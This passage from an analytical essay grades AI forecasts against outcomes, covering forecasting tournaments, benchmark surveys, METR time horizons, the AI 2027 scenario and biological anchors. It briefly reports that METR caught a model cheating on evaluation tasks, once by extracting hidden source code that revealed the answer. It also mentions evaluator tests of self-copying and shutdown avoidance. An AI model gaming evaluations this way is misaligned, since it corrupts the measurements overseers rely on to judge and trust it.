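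A follow-up study looked for near-term questions on which the two sides did differ. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, describes the study. It brought together 22 people in two groups. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and said how their estimates would change depending on how various questions resolved by 2030. Resolving the best of those questions would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by about one point.

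One question shows why. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they saw only a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer. Even if it did happen, their estimate would still be 24 percentage points below the worried group's starting estimate.

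The two sides also barely disagreed about whether powerful AI would exist by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed mostly about what would follow. This limits how far the correlation result applies to timelines, because the chance of extinction depends on many things besides the date of AGI. Near-term AI progress should be better evidence about when AGI will arrive than about whether it will kill everyone. The institute's summary does not give a correlation between accuracy and AGI dates, and its accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen. Scoring people on the AI questions alone would be a fairer test for timelines, but only a handful of those have resolved, so the scores would be mostly noise.

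The group results weakly suggest a link. The AI experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI results than the superforecasters did, and their median forecast for advanced AI was 14 years earlier. But this compares only two groups, and a general expectation of fast progress would produce both differences. Someone who expects AI to do everything soon will have a good record during a boom, whether or not they are right about AGI. For now, a good record on benchmarks justifies more trust in someone's next benchmark forecast, but only slightly more in their AGI date.

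Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to estimate lower risks from every source. Treating this ability as an early sign of skill would have led to the conclusion in 2023 that the low estimates deserved more trust, but the 2025 results on how well participants predicted events don't support that. Part of the reason is that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which doesn't necessarily mean they were poor judges of AI itself.

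### What will resolve in 2030

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists.

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15) | AI domain experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

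If Bostrom announces by 2030 that AGI exists, the result will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, by 99 to 91. A positive answer would therefore be much stronger evidence against long timelines than a negative answer would be for them. Using one named judge avoids the kind of confusion over votes that affected the LEAP panel, but it makes the answer depend on one person's idea of AGI and willingness to announce it.

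The forecasters also predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. Metaculus has a similar question about the first general AI system, but its criteria include assembling a model car instead of playing the game. Metaculus users' median is November 2030. If they are right, the event will more likely than not happen before 2035, an outcome to which the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance.

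The superforecasters' views on AGI also depended heavily on who answered and how the question was asked. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, while the smaller number who had answered the Bostrom question gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050. The later survey offered no prizes and defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. A result in 2030 that counts against the 1% forecast will not necessarily count against the 13% forecast.

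The other AI questions due in 2030 concern AI's economic effects, including US spending on computer research and development, labor force participation in OECD countries, and the share of US output from software and information services. The results should show whether the tournament's forecasters, who underestimated AI's test scores, also underestimated its economic impact. The 2030 climate questions cover global temperature, the cost of renewable hydrogen, direct air capture of carbon dioxide, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Both groups expected about two health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. The tournament also asked about the use of nuclear weapons.

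With those answers, the institute can check whether the people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030. This check requires no assumptions about the distant future, and it should come before anyone uses short-run records to choose between timelines. If accuracy over two years does not predict accuracy over eight, there is little reason to expect it to predict accuracy over 25.

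## Short-range forecasts checked in 2025 and 2026

Since the 2022 tournament, several groups have forecast AI progress one or two years ahead, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. The results help show whether forecasters still underestimate how fast AI improves. Like the tournament's results, they are less useful for choosing between AGI dates.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's abilities and effects at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter, and 421 took part. According to an Epoch AI analysis, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey of AI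 researchers, and 90% expected it by 2040. The sample therefore leans heavily towards people who think AI will transform the world soon.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
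| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

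The benchmark forecasts were good. On average, scores rose 1.2 times as much as the median respondent expected, and most of the excess came from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Some respondents had thought AI companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The news improved the forecasts, although respondents slightly overreacted to it.

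The revenue forecast was much worse, partly because its starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. So the old figure explains about two fifths of the error, and underestimated growth explains the rest. Respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

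Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the seven questions, 702 of the 906 valid intervals (77%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters. The figure was 87% for SWE-Bench but 58% for revenue. With only seven outcomes, one more surprise like the revenue result could have made the group look overconfident.

### Three risk ratings

Survey respondents also forecast whether AI would reach higher risk levels under the safety framework that OpenAI published in 2023. The median chance given for an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three increases happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be resolved.

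The Brier score of the three medians is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The respondents may still have known something about these risks, because their poor score depends on a single event. If the weapons rating had stayed the same, they would have had a good score of 0.12. The three increases also don't show that the probabilities were too low. If the probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three increases would happen about 12% of the time. The constant 50% forecast gives that outcome almost the same chance, 12.5%, so the evidence barely favours either forecast. The events probably weren't independent, since a single, more capable model can raise several ratings at once.

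### Early and late timelines with the same score

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, which is the most relevant result for AGI timelines. The early group's average score was −0.014 and the late group's was +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

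That calculation allows for luck in who answered the survey but not in how AI developed. Everyone forecast the same five benchmarks in the same year. The early group tended to predict higher scores, so somewhat faster progress that year might have put them ahead, while slower progress would have helped the late group.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. To see why the qualifier "naively" matters, we can compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the same result, as with forecasters A and B earlier. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio.

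Suppose one forecaster expects HLMI in 2030 and another in 2050. Both think the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 will be about 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The actual score is 40.7%. Both gave this result the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Anyone who trusted them equally before should still trust them equally, even though both forecasts were accurate. The ratio would also have been 1 if the score had been 10% or 90% and both forecasts had been badly wrong.

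Now suppose the first forecaster expected 45% and the second 35%, with the same standard deviation. For a score of x percent, the ratio in favour of the earlier date is

exp((x − 40) / 22.5).

| FrontierMath score | Evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 25% | HLMI in 2050, by 1.9 to 1 |
| 40.7% | HLMI in 2030, by 1.03 to 1 |
| 60% | HLMI in 2030, by 2.4 to 1 |

The actual result would raise the first forecaster's chance of being the better one from 50% to 50.8%. If that forecaster's predictions were right on average, it would take about ten independent benchmarks to reach odds of 10 to 1. The survey had five, and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

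Real forecasters disagree in this way. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial difference between him and Eli Lifland is how much they think they can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards HLMI. More benchmark results can't settle that disagreement if both expect the same scores.

Revenue might be a better test than benchmarks. In 2025 it grew much faster than the survey predicted, while most benchmark scores came in near their forecasts. This is some evidence against the view that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, which implies that revenue should lag behind the scores. But Epoch AI compared the early and late groups only on the benchmarks, so its comparison doesn't show which group forecast revenue more accurately.

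### Ten milestones for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. For each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She judged the tasks' status as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

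| Area | 80% prediction | Status in August | 20% prediction | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from reached |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not reached |
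| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably reached | Make a text game as good as an acclaimed one | Not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games somewhat ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

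A simple count neither supports nor refutes this. By mid-August, 60% of the forecast period had passed. If AI's chance of completing each task stayed constant over time, her probabilities implied about 3.7 successes by then. AI had completed three tasks if the visual novel counts, and five if the birthday party and the mathematics paper also count. Progress 40% faster than she expected would have implied about 4.6. Ten yes-or-no questions are too few to distinguish 3.7 from 4.6, especially when two of the answers are disputed.

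The dispute over the paper shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on its wording. Cotra was mostly thinking of AI proving new results, and AI systems had proved more than a dozen by August. But her prediction was about writing a publishable paper, and several people told her that AI could not yet explain its research well enough.

She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Partly for this reason, she did not automatically raise her probabilities for much larger changes, such as AI that outperforms a company's entire research staff.

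### A forecast overtaken during the survey

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'.

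Extrapolating the existing trend would have produced a more accurate forecast. On METR's revised task suite, the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and METR says the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The median expert's forecast implied a doubling time of 216 days, so the panel was in effect predicting a slowdown.

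METR has since tested newer models on longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If this is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon will be shorter, but it would have to be less than about a twelfth as long to fall below the experts' median. All three medians were therefore almost certainly too low.

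How far they missed depends on METR's methods. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models. The choice of curve alone could have pushed May's figure past every group's median. The results also depend on what METR counts as success. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual setup, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

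A longer time horizon on these tasks may not mean equal progress elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A panellist who underestimated the time horizon could still have been right to expect slow progress in work that needs judgement.

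LEAP's experts had also underestimated progress on a programming benchmark a few months earlier. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The question will count the best score on any set of problems, so the 2026 result can't be below 33%.

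The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems solved. As a reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in one set. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 had to solve only three more than that to reach the level that experts expected in 2030.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

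Of LEAP's forecasts, the one about mathematics now looks most wrong. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Some forecasters who gave low probabilities thought such problems required creativity that current AI lacked. One cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

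OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came about a year after the survey and surprised people at the company too. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI tried its model on all six problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said the team had not expected it to solve any.

The 2027 question may still resolve as "No". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full criteria, which require "credible reports" from the Clay institute that AI or AI-assisted humans have found a solution. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of that paper, took this to mean that Clay must formally recognise the solution. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that Clay's rules require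 publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution from September 2026 can't complete the two-year wait by the end of 2027.

Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but was more optimistic than the median expert about the later dates.

| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Mayland | Expert's Brier score if yes | Mayland's Brier score if yes |
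|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

If the Forecasting Research Institute accepts an earlier statement from Clay, Mayland will score worse than the median expert for 2027 because he read the rules closely. If it waits for formal recognition, he will score almost perfectly for 2027 and the median expert will score 0.01. The 2030 result is uncertain too. Clay took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. A similar delay would make the answer "No", which would favour the experts' 20% over Mayland's 40%.

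In September Clay published a *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). In December it published a *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), after Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found by mathematicians using AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six problems. The Forecasting Research Institute will have to decide whether statements like these meet its criteria.

The wording also makes it hard to tell what panellists believed about AI. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of finding a solution in time, and Clay a 40% chance of recognising it by the deadline, should have answered 20% for 2030. Many low forecasters mentioned Clay's waiting period, so the median expert may have underestimated AI by less than the median forecast of 20% suggests. The median expert probably still underestimated AI somewhat, because the waiting period hardly matters for 2040 and the median for that date was only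 60%.

Metaculus users faced different versions of the question. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) was about who would solve the next problem rather than when, and the crowd gave AI a 38% chance in November 2025. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) requires the AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. A third question, on the Riemann hypothesis, does not depend on whether AI gets the credit. Its 21 forecasters had a median of December 2059, which was 33 years too late.

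### Intervals that can't all be right

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before any outcome is known. The computer scientist Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about how AI would rank against human competitors in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that, whatever happens, at most half of them can be right.

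That alone doesn't prove poor calibration, because a calibrated crowd will sometimes miss together when something surprising happens. But Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. If no possible answer to any question falls inside 90% of the ranges, the overall hit rate can't reach 90%, whatever the outcomes.

Moving every range towards faster progress might make more of them contain the right answer, but they would still be too narrow and would still disagree. The AI Digest respondents did much better, with 77% of their 80% intervals containing the outcome. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, and fewer than half of them gave valid intervals on any question, so those who did may have been unusually careful.

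### Sixty-nine predictions without probabilities

The annual *State of AI Report* has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

Like the older hit rates, this one can't show calibration without probabilities. The authors say they deliberately choose unlikely events, but not how unlikely.

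The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for each verdict. One prediction was that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. The report counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in one category, web development, but acknowledged that the model did not lead overall. A stricter grader might have called it a partial hit.

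In the latest batch, two of the ten predictions were full hits and five were partial hits. Earlier batches had 31 full hits out of 59. If that rate still applied, two or fewer full hits out of ten would happen about 4% of the time, so one such result among eight batches isn't very surprising.

The authors say most of their misses got the direction right but the timing wrong. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. Up to the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial hits, they scored highest on companies' products and behaviour (75%) and lowest on geopolitics and investment (38% each).

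### Comparing the errors

| Forecasters | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Five benchmarks, 2025 | Slightly too low: scores rose 1.2 times as much as forecast |
| AI Digest respondents | AI revenue, 2025 | Too low: about half the outcome |
| AI Digest respondents | Public concern, 2025 | Too high: about three times the outcome |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Too low: 14% against at least 33% |
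| LEAP experts | 80% time horizon, 2026 | Too low: overtaken well before the end of the year |
| Cotra | Ten milestones, 2026 | Somewhat too slow in her judgement; no clear error by count |
| State of AI authors | Yearly events, 2018–2026 | Often too early |

The errors were larger in 2026 than in 2025, but this doesn't show that forecasting got worse, because different people were answering different questions. The AI Digest respondents mostly expected HLMI within 15 years, while the median LEAP expert put AGI in 2050. The AI Digest group also made better benchmark forecasts, but its shorter timelines may not be the reason, because respondents within the group who had shorter timelines were no more accurate than the rest.

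Forecast errors seem to depend more on the subject than on the year. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and long software tasks, as well as its revenue. Their forecasts were closer, or too high, where progress depended on public opinion, business deals or organising events. The split isn't simply between technology and society, since revenue also depends on customers. Shifting every forecast towards faster change would have improved the LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast but worsened the AI Digest forecasts for SWE-Bench and public concern.

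AI company leaders' forecasts have needed a correction in the other direction, so the correction that suits a cautious panel would make them less accurate. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026, again asking about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Entries closed on 25 January, and the main results are due in 2027 because the questions concern the end of 2026. If enough people took part in both years, comparing each person's errors across the two surveys would control for most of the differences between forecasters. The comparison could then show whether those who underestimated revenue in 2025 learned something about AI businesses or simply raised all their forecasts.

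## Scenarios and quantitative models checked against events

A scenario such as *AI 2027* describes one path of events in detail and gives no probability for it. Graders measure how far events have departed from that path, and in which direction, rather than marking the whole scenario true or false, because even ten independent details that were each 80% likely would all come true only 11% of the time. A quantitative model calculates its forecast date from inputs such as the growth of spending on chips, so anyone can check those inputs against later measurements long before the date arrives.

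### The pace multiplier

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each predicted quantity a pace multiplier, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

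For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13, or 0.19 times the predicted pace.

The pace of progress relative to the scenario varies greatly with the date and scoring method used. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, a gain of nine points in nine months. The scenario projected a gain of 13 points in about four months, so actual progress was about a third as fast. Companies also report scores for which the model tries each problem several times and a program picks one answer. The record for these scores rose from 70.3% to 80.2% by mid-2025, which is 0.67 times the scenario's pace.

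*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) points out that the scenario made only one other numerical prediction for mid-2025, which was that scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, would rise from 38% to 65%. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, the best score was 62% in late September and 70% on 3 October, which its author considered remarkably accurate for an August target. But a month or two is a long delay for a forecast made four months ahead. If the target was the start of August, AI took about six months to make four months' predicted progress, again 0.67 times the predicted pace.

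### Sixty-five per cent, or eighty-four

Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029.

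The date depends on how one averages the results.

| Method | Pace | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average of categories | 58% | Spring 2028 |
| Highest average of categories | 66% | Late 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so averaging all 15 gives a faster pace than averaging the categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they thought computing power deserved less weight. That seems reasonable, but the choice can move the date by almost a year.

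A graphing error had a similar effect. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's April 2025 model. The graph published with the scenario mistakenly showed a different path, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that one.

The lowest figure, 17%, was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo had since concluded that uplift was lower in early 2025 than they had thought. In a hypothetical case, they first estimate that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and predict a rise to 1.4, but later decide that it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The rise matches the prediction, but the pace measured from the original estimate of 1.2 is zero. The 17% therefore mostly reflects their overestimate of uplift in early 2025 rather than slow growth afterwards.

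In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put progress at 70–90% of its predicted pace, using 75% for their calculations. At 75%, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. AI had improved quickly since the previous grading, but the team had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore can't be read as a measured acceleration.

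The biggest miss in August was public concern about AI, as measured by a survey. A reader suggested leaving it out because public concern doesn't speed up AI progress, and Kokotajlo thought that might have been better. Leaving it out would have raised the pace further.

By November the uplift prediction looked much more accurate. The scenario predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and Lifland and colleagues, drawing on METR's assessment, estimated 1.7 for Anthropic. If that disputed estimate is right, uplift had nearly caught up with the prediction within the year, after seeming to grow at a sixth of the predicted pace.

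### Grading one's own scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo published every prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet, and in February they preferred the averages that made their scenario look worse. But they had to estimate some outcomes themselves, including uplift and the size of the largest training runs, which companies keep secret. Forecasters may find it hard to keep such estimates from favouring their own predictions.

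Independent grading also has problems. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* notes that one tracker reported "100% accuracy" in 2025, but that the items it had marked correct were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario came out. Another volunteer followed 53 predictions and in spring 2026 rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as too early to judge. The volunteer thought most predictions about AI's abilities were running behind schedule, while those about security and government were often ahead.

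The early parallels are the most striking. In the scenario, an AI trained to write code becomes a good hacker as a side effect, and in April 2026 Anthropic's safety testers described Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who had thought the scenario far-fetched lists several such parallels and moves a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. The forecaster admits that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they were. People also notice matches more easily than absences. China plays a major part in the scenario, but in August Lifland and colleagues found no sign of the national AI effort it describes for mid-2026.

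An earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, raised the same difficulty. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years it covered. This is high praise for something written before ChatGPT, but it doesn't score the scenario's accuracy. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged one miss: AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared.

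*AI 2027* follows its authors' most likely year, not their later medians, so progress can be slower than in the scenario without being slower than those medians implied. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while Lifland's median was 2030. Steady progress towards 2030 would have run at 33–40% of the scenario's pace. The measured pace was 65%, faster than his median implied, yet he moved his median later during 2025.

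This would be reasonable if he expected the last steps to be much harder than the early ones. But then the pace over the first nine months is weak evidence of when the last steps will happen. Kokotajlo, who takes the method more seriously, also gave it little weight. In August he moved his date for automated coding by one month to account for the 75% pace.

### Scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

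Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A scorecard from mid-2026 rates three of its eight main claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

The accurate predictions are mostly about inputs. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold a year combined. Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold growth. Much of the measured period had already passed when he wrote, so he was partly describing growth that had already happened. Investment grew faster than he predicted.

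Revenue was below Aschenbrenner's rough projection of an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026, the highest count was about $60 billion. One grader called this his clearest miss, but a reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was a good result for such a forecast.

The scorecard rates one of Aschenbrenner's claims as wrong, his prediction that freely downloadable models would fade. The best of them were three to six months behind the leading companies' models. Aschenbrenner was right if the claim is read more narrowly, as a prediction that the very best models would stay proprietary. The scorecard's author chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it, and readers disputed the verdict. The author also concedes that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, which favours numerical predictions over strategic ones that may matter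 more. AGI by 2027 was among the claims still open.

### Biological anchors and its inputs

The oldest of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. As Epoch AI explains, the model estimates how much computing power it would take to train such an AI and when somebody will be able to afford it. Cotra estimated the requirement by comparing AI training with six quantities from biology, including the computation a human brain does as a person grows up and all the computation animals' brains did over the course of evolution.

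The second part multiplies the growth rates of training spending, computing power per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. The result is growth in "effective compute", which counts a doubling of efficiency the same as a doubling of hardware.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these rates with Epoch AI's later measurements. It considers Cotra's model together with Tom Davidson's 2023 successor, which used similar rates but let AI speed up its own development.

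| Growth per year | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The predictions for spending and hardware prices were close. The predictions for algorithms produced about three quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models also did not account for companies starting to run their training for longer.

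Cotra had warned that this was the input she had thought about least. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold growth in efficiency a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but not on an AI that doesn't exist yet. According to Alexander, later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Using the study's figure unchanged would have reduced the error, but 1.7 is still far below 3.0.

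Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also estimates that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. Some of the methods behind this estimate would understate the rate if the developers with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, and overstate it in the opposite case.

To see how much the error matters, suppose that transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, and that growth was constant. Effective compute would reach that level in about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in less than 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

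### What went wrong, and whether it did

Alexander concludes that Cotra's reasoning was mostly excellent but one bad input made the answer wrong. He credits two early critics with seeing part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed how little evidence supported the figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value for such inputs. A range of values would have put more probability on early dates.

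Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He thought the biological quantities were irrelevant to the computing requirement, and he expected researchers to find a new approach before 2050 if the current one was too slow. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, an early defence, argued that he was mostly criticizing assumptions the report didn't make. In 2026 Alexander thought that Yudkowsky had been right to expect earlier dates, but that no new approach had been needed.

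*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects Alexander's argument that the strange anchors did no harm because the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one. It argues that a process that produces absurd estimates at both ends gives no reason to trust the middle. For instance, nematode worms account for over 90% of the evolutionary figure. The reply also argues that a new approach did arrive, with models that think for longer before answering. These models improved greatly without the hundredfold increases in training that had separated earlier generations. A commenter objected that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

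Another critic suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that she would have offset a higher estimate of algorithmic progress by adjusting something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithms existed, which left her little freedom. But when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, and attributed them more to further thought and conversation than to events. This shows that the model could have given earlier dates in 2020 with no new data, though it doesn't show that she bowed to pressure.

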